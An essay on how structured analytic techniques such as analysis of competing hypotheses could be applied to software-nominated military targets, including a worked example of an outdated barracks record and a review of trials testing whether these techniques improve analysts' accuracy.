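If it takes two hours to locate a building afresh, checking all 900 targets would have taken 1,800 hours to catch one known error, which seems worthwhile to avoid those deaths and a diplomatic crisis. Checking the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. Hamre's idea of a stricter standard for city office buildings than for refineries becomes more useful as the volume grows, because it directs checking to places that are easy to confuse.

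The Iraq estimate correctly judged that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond the United Nations' limit, even though the same agencies produced this part to the same deadline and with the same suspicions as the rest. The Senate committee found that it described the underlying intelligence accurately. Haste and a shared presumption did not produce an error where the evidence was good, which suggests that they do most damage where evidence is thin, although one correct judgement is limited support for that conclusion.

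The objection that these errors are obvious only in hindsight is weaker when somebody disagreed at the time. Air Force analysts wrote in the estimate itself that Iraq's small drones were more likely to have other uses than delivering biological weapons. Energy Department experts disputed the purpose of the tubes, and an officer telephoned Naples with doubts about the target three days before the bombing. They were right without knowing how events would turn out, using information that others had or could have obtained. But agencies also receive many doubts that prove mistaken, and the inquiries did not count them, so their findings don't show how often doubters are right. A commander needs to know that when deciding how often a doubt should stop a strike.

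Reviews of errant strikes, such as those Bradley ordered, cannot supply that number or the rate of unnoticed errors. A command could estimate both by recording every objection, including those it overruled, and by randomly sampling approved nominations that nobody had questioned. Analysts who had not seen the original files would then identify each building in the sample from scratch.

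## How would a structured analytic technique be applied to a nominated target?

The doubt about the Belgrade target came from an officer who learned of the nomination by chance. Structured analytic techniques are meant to make such doubts routine by having analysts write down their assumptions and other possible explanations for the evidence. The analysts who use them mostly study governments, armies and armed groups, so applying one to a single building takes some adaptation.

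### Three families of technique

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes three families of structured analytic techniques. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to see, contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sorts 12 techniques into these families. The right-hand column below adapts each family to a building that software has nominated as a barracks.

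| Family | Techniques | What analysts would ask about the building |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Key assumptions check, quality of information check, indicators of change, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) | What must be true for this to be a barracks, and how good is the evidence? |
| Contrarian | Devil's advocacy, Team A/Team B, high-impact/low-probability analysis, "What if?" analysis | What is the best case that it is something else? |
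| Imaginative | Brainstorming, outside-in thinking, red team analysis, alternative futures | What else could it be, and how would the enemy use it? |

The boundaries between techniques are loose. The US Army's manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), classes ACH as a contrarian technique. In the CIA's primer, a red team takes an adversary's point of view, but the red team proposed after the Kabul strike would have been closer to devil's advocacy.

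### Checking assumptions and sources

The key assumptions check in the Army manual has four steps. Analysts review their current line of thinking, write down the evidence and premises they accept as true, and ask why each one must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. They then cut the list to the assumptions the conclusion requires and consider what information would undermine them.

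For a nominated barracks, the list would include the assumptions that the record was correct when it was written, that the building's use has not changed since, and that the coordinates belong to the building in the record. An analyst who takes the software's recommendation as confirmation is also assuming that the software used information besides the record. According to the manual, analysts cannot effectively check their own assumptions because they often hold them without noticing, so a colleague should take part.

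In a quality of information check, analysts review each source for accuracy, see whether the sources corroborate one another, reconsider information they had dismissed, flag circular reporting, check how they interpreted ambiguous information, and state their confidence. Circular reporting occurs when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several claims. In the manual's example, a team looking for air defence missiles finds 20 reports from the past 120 days. It drops one because a single source had told several collection teams the same thing, and another because its source lacked credibility.

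The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has analysts ask how current their geospatial data are. It recommends checking sources during the first full review of the information, since any delay gives bias time to form. This advice suits machine nominations. A nomination based on an old record is a form of circular reporting, but its new date, different format and score make it harder to spot than a duplicate report.

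### The eight steps of ACH

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), invented by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, is the most elaborate of the common techniques. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republished articles written for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter on ACH describes the form of confirmation bias that worried him, in which analysts find plenty of support for their favoured answer without noticing that most of it fits other answers equally well. The procedure has eight steps.

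1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that should be visible but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
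4. Refine the matrix by rewording hypotheses and removing evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including those that did not come first.
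8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Heuer regarded the third step as perhaps the most important, because it shows which evidence is diagnostic. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it gives little help in deciding which illness. Many facts in a target file have the same limitation. Trucks at night, for example, are consistent with a weapons store, a bakery or a supermarket.

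### An invented nomination

An eight-year-old record lists a two-storey building on the edge of a town as a barracks. Targeting software nominates the building. An image from last month shows a painted sports court and an open, unguarded gate onto the street. A technical college's web pages give the building's address and this term's timetable.

The four hypotheses are that the building is still military, that it was a barracks and became a college, that soldiers and students both use it, and that the barracks exists but the coordinates in the record point to a different building. In the matrix, C stands for consistent and I for inconsistent.

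| Evidence | Still military | Converted to civilian use | Mixed use | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record from eight years ago | C | C | C | C |
| Software's recommendation | C | C | C | C |
| Recent imagery | I | C | C | C |
| College's web pages | I | C | C | C |
| **Inconsistencies** | **2** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The old record is consistent with every hypothesis, since a barracks can become a college in eight years and a mistake in the coordinates would produce the same entry. The recommendation is also consistent with every hypothesis because, in this example, the software took its label from the record and would have nominated the building whichever hypothesis was true. The analyst therefore removes both rows in step 4. The two remaining rows are evidence against the building still being an ordinary barracks.

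The analyst can therefore reject the label in the file, but the other three hypotheses are tied, and they call for different actions. If the coordinates are wrong, the real barracks is somewhere else and still needs to be found. If soldiers and students share the building, the commander and legal adviser have a much harder decision than it appears from the file. The last steps of ACH help the analyst decide what to look for next. An old image with guard posts at this spot would favour conversion over a wrong location, while military vehicles at a side entrance would favour mixed use.

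This result depends on how the analyst reads the first two rows. A colleague might treat the record as evidence of what the building is today, and mark it as inconsistent with the conversion and wrong-location hypotheses. If the colleague also counts the recommendation as a separate item, each of those hypotheses gets a second inconsistency.

| How the analyst treats the record and the recommendation | Still military | Converted | Mixed use | Wrong location |
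|---|---|---|---|---|
| As old information that fits everything | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As one item of current evidence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| As two items of current evidence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the bottom row, a college looks no more likely than a barracks, and mixed use alone ranks first. Mixed use has no inconsistencies in any version because it is vague enough to fit all the evidence. An analyst could forward the site as partly military even though the only sign of soldiers is one outdated entry counted twice.

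Heuer included some safeguards against this. He treats the count of inconsistencies as only a rough ranking and says the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. In Step 6, he also suggests going back to original source materials, which would reveal where the recommendation came from. But the matrix doesn't record an item's origin, so two rows from one source look the same as two independent rows. The Army manual warns that ACH can lead to an inaccurate conclusion when the evidence comes mainly from a single source.

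### The same building with odds

Heuer also allowed analysts to fill the cells with probabilities. For each cell, the analyst estimates how likely it would be to see this item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. With only two hypotheses, military and civilian, the calculation is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if military ÷ probability of the evidence if civilian)

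Suppose nine in ten records of this age and type are still correct. The odds that the site is military then start at 9 to 1. Suppose also that an image like last month's would be seen at 60 per cent of civilian sites and 3 per cent of military ones, which makes it 20 times as likely if the site is civilian. The image lowers the odds to 9 to 20, so the chance that the site is military is 9 ÷ 29, or about 31 per cent.

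The analyst then turns to the software's recommendation. Across all sites, the software is ten times as likely to recommend a given military building as a given civilian one, so the analyst multiplies the military side of the odds by ten. The odds that the building is military are now 90 to 20, a probability of about 82 per cent.

Multiplying the odds by ten is a mistake, even though the tenfold figure may be accurate. Among buildings that the record lists as barracks, this software recommends those that have changed use as readily as those that have not. Its recommendation is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so the correct multiplier is 1. The analyst had already used the record to set the starting odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying by ten counts the record twice.

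Real software may draw on several sources, so the right multiplier could lie between 1 and 10. In this example, anything above about 2.2 would make the building more likely military than civilian. An analyst therefore needs to know what produced this label. Knowing that the platform takes in many data feeds does not help, because the label may still have been determined by the old record.

Evidence for civilian use needs the same scrutiny. If the college's web pages were independent of the image and five times as likely for a civilian site as for a military one, the odds of the site being military would fall to 9 to 100, or about 8 per cent. But if someone had labelled the court in the image "college sports ground" after reading the web pages, the label would not count as further evidence.

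The starting odds also matter. If only six in ten old records were still correct, the image alone would reduce the chance of a military site to about 7 per cent. An analyst who has to write down a number can at least see that the answer depends on how quickly records go out of date, which analysts don't have to estimate when they fill the cells with C and I.

### Devil's advocacy and red teaming

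According to the Army manual, a devil's advocate usually did not help reach the view being challenged. The advocate states the conclusion and its main points and assumptions, picks the assumptions that look weakest, and reviews the data behind them for gaps or deception. The advocate then highlights evidence for an alternative and presents the findings. For the invented building, the advocate would attack the assumption that its use has not changed and argue that it is a college.

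William Colby, then director of the CIA, proposed making this a formal role after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, as *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts. According to the manual, people who strongly favour a judgement will resist the exercise, and it can turn into an argument in which analysts take sides.

The manual allows analysts to conclude that the original judgement stands and deserves more confidence. This is risky when the advocate has seen only the target file, because failing to argue convincingly that the building is a college is then weak evidence about what the building is.

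A red team that takes the enemy's side would consider how a local commander might use the building, and whether the college could be a disguise. Heuer advised against ruling out deception because there is no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. But a disguised barracks could have the same sports court, open gate and timetable as a real college, so the red team could explain away all of this evidence as part of the disguise. American analysts fell into the same reasoning about Iraq in 2002. A red team that proposes a disguise should therefore say what would be hard to fake, such as hundreds of students arriving on term days and staying away in the holidays, and then check for it.

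"What if?" analysis may suit targeting better than either. Analysts assume that a surprising event has already happened and work backwards to explain it. Here they would assume that the strike has killed students, and ask why the file listed the building as a barracks. The obvious answers are that the record was old, nobody opened the recent image and the software repeated the record. Analysts can check all of these before the strike, and a short version might take only a few minutes.

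### Minutes per nomination, hours per technique

Most of these techniques are slow. A developer named Roberts writes in the online notes *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* that the technique takes teams "hours or even days". Almost everyone interviewed by Artner and colleagues at RAND said that many analysts find structured techniques too time-consuming, especially for short deadlines. Supporters told them that using the techniques early saves time later in editing and coordination. That saving applies more to long written assessments than to a target file.

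Suppose, optimistically, that a small team can run ACH on one building in three analyst-hours. Doing this for the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran would take 3,000 hours. Working eight-hour shifts, 375 analysts could do that in a day, or 13 could have done it over the month before the strikes.

Lack of time is therefore a good reason not to run ACH on a target that appears during the day's operations, but a weak one for targets that have been on a list for years, including many of those in Iran. The records of these long-listed targets are also the most likely to be out of date.

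A force could also save the full procedure for doubtful cases. If analysts spent three minutes on each of 1,000 nominations and ran ACH on the 100 that looked weakest, the work would take 350 hours. To pick those 100, they could ask whether the file contains anything recent that does not derive from the original record. The answer is yes or no, so it does not depend on an analyst already feeling suspicious. Heuer thought practised analysts could absorb the basic ideas of ACH into their ordinary thinking and keep the eight steps for highly controversial issues.

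The type of question and the amount of evidence also limit how well ACH fits targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency separates questions of fact, which have one correct answer, from questions of judgement, which make up most intelligence analysis. Heuer's own example, whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, was a question of judgement that no photograph could have settled. What a building is used for today is much closer to a question of fact, so a fresh image is usually more useful than an hour of discussion. According to the Army manual, ACH is most effective when there is a large amount of data, but a target file may hold only three or four items. In targeting, ACH is probably most useful for showing analysts which further evidence they need.

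### The triage trap

Even an analyst with plenty of time can only weigh the alternatives they know about. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI systems can determine which options people see. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command. In automation bias, as Talbert defines it, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system filters out the other targets and shows a single "best" one, so the commander can only approve or refuse it.

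Talbert concludes that training people to be sceptical will not solve this, because they cannot doubt an option they were never shown. Armed forces would have to specify in doctrine when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the process somewhat. Talbert also proposes that one person find a target and another authorise it, that the system hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and that the person authorising a strike give a one-sentence reason for it. Giving that reason would serve as a brief assumptions check, though Talbert expects that such steps could become a formality under pressure.

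The invented building shows how filtering could make ACH fail. Suppose the software attaches the record and its own recommendation to the file, but not the image or the web pages. An analyst who treats both items as current evidence will find them inconsistent with conversion and with a wrong location, but consistent with a barracks. In the version with odds, the 9 to 1 odds that the building is military become 90 to 1, or about 99 per cent. The analyst has followed the procedure and is more confident in the wrong answer. Step 1 might still prompt someone to suggest a college, but nothing in the file would support the idea.

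The argument for the triage trap is stronger than the evidence for it. Talbert's main example is Lavender, whose facts are disputed. Another is a training exercise in which software gave low priority to video of a man slipping out of a hotel. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his walk. The software had filtered out the right answer, but the analyst could still find it because the raw footage was available.

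Talbert's distinction between the triage trap and automation bias also depends on defining automation bias narrowly. If an analyst could have opened the newer image but did not because the software raised no alert, that is an error of omission, a form of automation bias. If the analyst had no access to the image, or no way of knowing that it existed, the fault is in the system's design. The triage trap covers both cases, but scepticism helps only in the first.

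### When the format looks like proof

A completed matrix also looks the same whether or not anyone checked what went into it. Heuer valued the matrix as an audit trail of how an analyst reached a judgement. But the matrix records that someone marked the imagery as consistent with a barracks, not whether they opened the image. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises".

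The danger increases as a file moves up the chain of command. A commander who receives a standard report with a list of alternatives, a confidence level and a sentence rejecting each alternative may reasonably assume that somebody investigated the alternatives. If an analyst under time pressure filled in those sections after deciding, or a language model wrote them, the report is more persuasive than a bare label but no better supported. Adding a column to the matrix for each item's origin and date would make an unchecked claim easier to notice. In the invented case, "barracks record, eight years old" would appear in two of the four rows.

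### Having AI run the techniques

Software could save much of the time that ACH takes. In an early trial published by Lawfare, researchers gave ChatGPT Heuer's eight steps and had it analyse whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They found its output superficial without careful prompting. Roberts later built a program that divides ACH into separate queries. A language model proposes hypotheses, generates evidence for and against each one, and scores each piece of evidence against each hypothesis from −5 to +5. The program then adds up the scores. A human reviews the table, adds missing evidence, adjusts the scores and makes the decision.

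With four hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, this takes 53 queries, which a computer can run far faster than a team could fill in the matrix. But the method adds positive and negative scores, whereas Heuer's rule gives little weight to supporting evidence. A barracks hypothesis could gain enough points from the record and the recommendation to cancel out those it loses from the image. The model also generates the evidence, so a targeting analyst would have to trace every item to a real source.

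*GroundWork* (2026) leaves more to the analyst, who in its intelligence scenario writes two competing judgements and then uses the tool to evaluate both against a collection of documents. However, a document missing from the collection cannot count for either judgement.

The techniques do not reliably improve a model's own reasoning. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 988 cases from science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation, with the conclusions removed. Each model proposed explanations or ideas worth investigating, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs and rated them, and the 15 models' ratings spanned more than 360 points.

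Using the techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, and a model's initial strength was a poor predictor of whether its rating would rise or fall. Zhong and colleagues found that one way the process failed was by reducing the number of candidate hypotheses. None of the cases involved targeting, and the ratings measure the quality of the proposals, not whether the models found the truth. Still, if "wrong location" were the correct hypothesis and a model dropped it while shortening its list, the analyst would receive a neat matrix that omitted the right answer.

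A more promising job for AI is to look for evidence against a nomination. In 2023 the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched REASON, a programme to develop software that points analysts to relevant information they have not considered, including information that contradicts their view. gwaipa's *LLMs to Fill the Void* adds that REASON also compares competing explanations and exposes gaps in reasoning. For the invented building, such software could search for the address, find the college's timetable and show it to the analyst within seconds.

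A structured analytic technique would independently check a nomination only if it searched beyond the database behind that nomination and the analyst could open what it found. The second condition is an open research question for a US Air Force intelligence unit, which asks in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* how to verify that a language model's intelligence summaries can be traced to their underlying sources.

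## Do structured analytic techniques improve judgement when they are tested?

A command that spends three analyst-hours on one building needs evidence that the procedure improves the answer. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article on the CIA's website, calls Heuer's work "widely influential", but agencies adopted ACH and similar techniques mainly because they seemed sensible. The CIA's 2009 primer states that ACH has proved highly effective with large amounts of data, but Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that the primer cites no evidence for this. Researchers have run few trials, most of them small, and the results give little reason to believe that ACH makes analysts more accurate.

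### The first trials of ACH

In January 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early trial with analysts at joint intelligence centres. He compared analysts who tested hypotheses using a structured method with analysts who worked less formally, on two problems with fewer than 20 items of evidence each. According to Artner and colleagues, the structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) credits the method with "significant advantages" but leaves out the second problem.

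Cheikes, Brown and colleagues measured confirmation bias in the next trial, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned 12 of the 24 to use ACH. A journal published the experiment in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, so reviews that cite Lehner refer to the same 24 people.

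Participants judged what had caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship *Iowa*. The three possible explanations were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among the explanations.

The researchers then tested whether a person's current belief affected how they scored the next batch of evidence. A correlation of 0 means it had no effect, and a higher correlation means a stronger bias.

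| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH greatly reduced the bias among people who had never been analysts but did not help experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The result for experienced analysts rests on only five who used ACH and seven who did not. The significance test also treated each person's nine pairs of scores as independent, which overstates the evidence for a difference between the groups.

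Participants showed the bias by giving stronger scores to evidence for the explanation they already favoured. They hardly ever read contrary evidence as support; only 14 of 984 ratings ran in the opposite direction to the researchers' own. At a targeting desk, an analyst with this bias might note the newer photograph, mark it as slightly inconsistent with "barracks" and move on.

ACH also did not weaken participants' first impressions. The first two batches of evidence favoured ramming and sabotage, but by the end the researchers' own ratings favoured static electricity. Both groups still rated ramming the most likely cause. Average confidence in static electricity rose from 23 to 32 points among ACH users and fell from 30 to 29 among the others, but the difference between these changes was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so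 the trial could not measure accuracy.

### Fifty British analysts

A trial at a British intelligence organisation did measure accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 50 working analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to receive half a day of ACH training either before or after the task. Two papers describe the trial. Mandel and colleagues studied the probabilities that the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the analysts' written working.

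Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The scenario gave each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. It also listed how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are independent, the right answer comes from multiplying each tribe's population share by the chance of each fact in that tribe, then scaling the four results to add up to 100 per cent. The last column shows that answer, and the two columns before it show shortcut estimates calculated from the same data.

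| Tribe | Share of population | Facts that fit less than half the tribe | Probability from the 12 facts alone | Probability from facts and population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

The task is awkward for ACH, which has no step for starting odds. A user who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose Acanda, the least likely tribe, and would put the chance that the man came from a hostile tribe at 69 per cent instead of 54. Counting inconsistencies doesn't single out a tribe either, because three of the four tie if a fact counts as inconsistent when it fits less than half of a tribe.

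| | Trained in ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
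| Final conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Random guessing would have found the right tribe a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. The small difference between them is weak evidence about ACH, because with groups of this size the data are compatible with ACH lowering the success rate by 24 percentage points or raising it by 29. The errors in the probabilities are more informative, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups' errors runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. A large benefit on this task is therefore unlikely.

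ACH users did judge individual facts better. Their ratings of each fact's usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with its real value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But people who rated the facts better were more accurate about the tribe only in the other group. The ACH users seem to have lost the benefit of examining the evidence when they combined it.

Only 5 of the 25 followed the technique's central rule of relying on inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues think was an improvement because it discards less information.

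Mandel and colleagues show how the rule can fail with an example that scores five items of evidence from −2 to +2 against two hypotheses. Hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative scores, so it favours B, even though four items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's philosophy of science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a report that contradicts a claim about a particular building may be wrong, so it rarely refutes the claim on its own.

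Because so few analysts followed the rule, the trial tested ACH as an agency teaches it rather than as Heuer designed it. That may be more useful, because people elsewhere also depart from his design. Dhami and colleagues cite army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after repeated instructions. In the procedure that a UK Ministry of Defence handbook calls ACH, analysts score how likely each item of evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores, including those for supporting evidence.

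### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The largest improvement in the British trial came from arithmetic that the researchers did on the analysts' finished answers. The four tribes were the only possibilities, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. Suppose an analyst answers 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which adds up to 120. The correction takes five points from each, leaving 15, 25, 35 and 25, which is the smallest overall change that brings the total to 100.

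Correcting the answers cut the average error from 23 to 15 points and removed most of the gap between ACH users and the others. Averaging the corrected answers across analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, leaving an error of about 9 points.

Some comparisons make these gains less impressive. The same correction cut the error of randomly generated answers from 33 to 21 points, a similar proportion, so much of the benefit came from removing impossible totals. Someone who answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have been off by about 13 points, and someone who copied out the population shares and ignored the information about the man would have been off by about 10, almost as good as the corrected and averaged work of trained analysts.

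That last figure is relevant to a targeting unit, which could get the equivalent of the population shares by checking a sample of its eight-year-old barracks records to see what share were still right. Averaging analysts' judgements is a less promising remedy for machine nominations, because it works when analysts make different mistakes and would not remove an error they had all taken from the same screen.

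### Other trials of ACH

Other experiments have mostly had similar results. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that British intelligence staff learn and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Psychologists later tested the technique with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Some had training in ACH, and the rest had only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and they reached similar views of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

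The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university evaluated two hypotheses. Most of those who saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses as columns, relied only on supporting evidence, as did most of those who read plain text. This was less common among those who saw a table with the hypotheses as rows. If the result holds for working analysts, this would be an easy change to make.

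Heuer wanted analysts to work with colleagues who had different perspectives. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, describes an experiment with software for doing ACH in groups. Groups that mixed people with different initial views were less biased than groups of like-minded people, but not significantly less biased than people working alone, perhaps because coordinating took effort. The experiment seems to be the one that colleagues of Pirolli published in 2008. As Dhami and colleagues point out, it had no comparison group working without ACH, so it can't show whether using ACH is better than not using it.

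### Devil's advocacy, brainstorming and looser methods

The broadest review of structured techniques is Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which assessed 12 of them using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, brainstorming and ACH.

The case for devil's advocacy rests on a finding that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. But Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the answer they already preferred. The findings may be compatible, since new information from an advocate gives a group a reason to reconsider, but an advocate who argues only because they were assigned the role may just give the others practice in defending their view.

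Brainstorming can produce more hypotheses, but the usual face-to-face method may be the wrong one. Coulthart found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, both in the review and in an experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence. Wider brainstorming research compares, for example, five people talking in a room with five people working separately, whose lists the researchers merge after removing duplicates. The people working separately usually produce more ideas. A targeting cell could therefore have each analyst write down what a building might be before anyone speaks. "College" is then more likely to be on the list, though the group still has to choose correctly from it.

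Writing out alternative scenarios has a poorer record as a way of predicting events. In two experiments by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, it made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to forecast one.

More flexible help has done better in at least one comparison. IARPA-funded researchers recruited graduates online and had them reason through cases in one of three ways: unaided, with a technique that fixed the order of the steps, or with software that supported reasoning without a set order. People using the software reasoned better than those in either of the other groups. Better reasoning should lead to better answers, though the British trial showed that people can improve at one stage of a task without improving the result.

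### Why the reviews disagree

Coulthart endorsed ACH more strongly in a 2017 article, writing that it was "found to be effective" and had a highly credible evidence base. More recent reviewers have accepted the evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found none for ACH. Other reviewers examined six experiments on ACH and concluded that it has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to require analysts to learn or use it.

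Timing explains some of the disagreement, because the British trial had not yet appeared in 2017. The earlier trials were all small, and their results were mixed. Structured methods helped on one of Folker's two problems and in one of the two groups that judged the *Iowa* explosion, which an optimist can count as support. Mandel and colleagues answer that, in the *Iowa* study, the analysts were the group that did not benefit. They call Coulthart's conclusion unwarranted and object that some of the early studies had no suitable comparison group.

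Reviewers also differ over what counts as success. Early studies mostly tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, and almost none measured whether it made people's probability estimates more accurate. Someone can weigh evidence more fairly and still reach the wrong answer, especially if they ignore how common each possibility was to begin with.

Evidence that one part of ACH helps also does not show that the whole procedure does. Considering alternatives might well help people even if the eight steps do not. Coulthart's dissertation, the most favourable review, found that weighting evidence appears to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis. This finding supports the critics, because the search for contrary evidence is what distinguishes ACH.

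One weakness in the critics' case is that Mandel and frequent collaborators produced much of the negative evidence. Whitesmith and the researchers who tested law students were not part of that team, which reduces this weakness, but another large trial with working analysts would reduce it more.

### The case for the techniques

Advocates say that structured techniques also make an analyst's reasoning visible to colleagues and readers, and there is some evidence for this. In the British trial, 15 ACH users tested how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one analyst in the other group, but only the ACH users had been told to do so. Artner and colleagues reviewed intelligence papers and found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements more clearly. Analysts had chosen when to use a technique,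 so the difference may partly reflect the topic or the analyst.

However, the audit trail is less reliable than it looks. Nine of the 25 British ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, so a supervisor who read the matrix to find out how they had decided would have misunderstood.

Analysts often like the method. Pirolli describes an unpublished study at NIST, the US standards agency, in which analysts worked on cases with and without ACH software. They found the software easy to learn and expected it to make their work more thorough. Heuer and Pherson argue that a technique has "face validity" if its design addresses a proven problem in human thinking and it appears to work. But a technique can appear to work to the people using it without making them more accurate, and only a comparison with other analysts would reveal this.

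In the only direct comparison of novices and experienced analysts, which used the *Iowa* explosion, ACH helped people with no experience but not the analysts, who had a median of nine and a half years. This is evidence against another objection defenders can raise, that the trials relied on novices. The objection has some basis, because the British analysts were mostly new to the job and had only half a day to learn the eight steps.

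The objection about artificial tasks is stronger. The tribe problem supplied every hypothesis, fact and probability, while ACH is supposed to help people think of hypotheses and notice missing evidence. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on a well-defined problem should succeed on real ones, which are less clear. This does not fully answer the objection. Almost every analyst in both groups identified all four tribes, so the study could not show whether ACH's step for generating hypotheses helps.

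In 2009 Heuer questioned whether accuracy was the right test, arguing that circumstances change after an analyst makes a judgement and that one outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. His objection is fair for forecasts, but it applies much less to judgements about how a nominated building is currently used, because researchers running a trial can know the answer.

### How often analysts use the techniques

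Two surveys of practice suggest that many analysts do not use structured techniques, despite the training and the 2004 law. Artner and colleagues looked for these techniques in 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014.

| Sample | Papers that visibly used a technique |
|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 6 of 29 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 4 of 14 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 8 of 20 |
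| Total | 18 of 63 (29%) |

Ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, and none visibly used ACH. Analysts may have filled in a matrix while drafting and left it out of the paper. Artner and colleagues think unreported use of techniques was unlikely in most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all included notes on research methods.

In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, about one in three said they never used the techniques. Analysts with more training in them, and those who thought them valuable, were more likely to use them. Time pressure had no statistically significant relationship with use. This is some evidence against the common complaint that the techniques take too long, although a survey of 80 people could miss a modest effect. The finding also may not apply to targeting, where deadlines can be much shorter.

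Agencies could have settled some of these disputes with their own records. But in 2014, none of the agencies that Artner and colleagues studied routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis, and official reviews of finished reports did not assess accuracy. Folker had described the dispute as one over whether analysis is an art or a science. If it is an art, agencies should pick the analysts with the best records and develop their expertise in a particular field. If it is a science, they should train analysts to choose and apply a suitable method for each problem. To do either well, agencies need to know how often their analysts are right.

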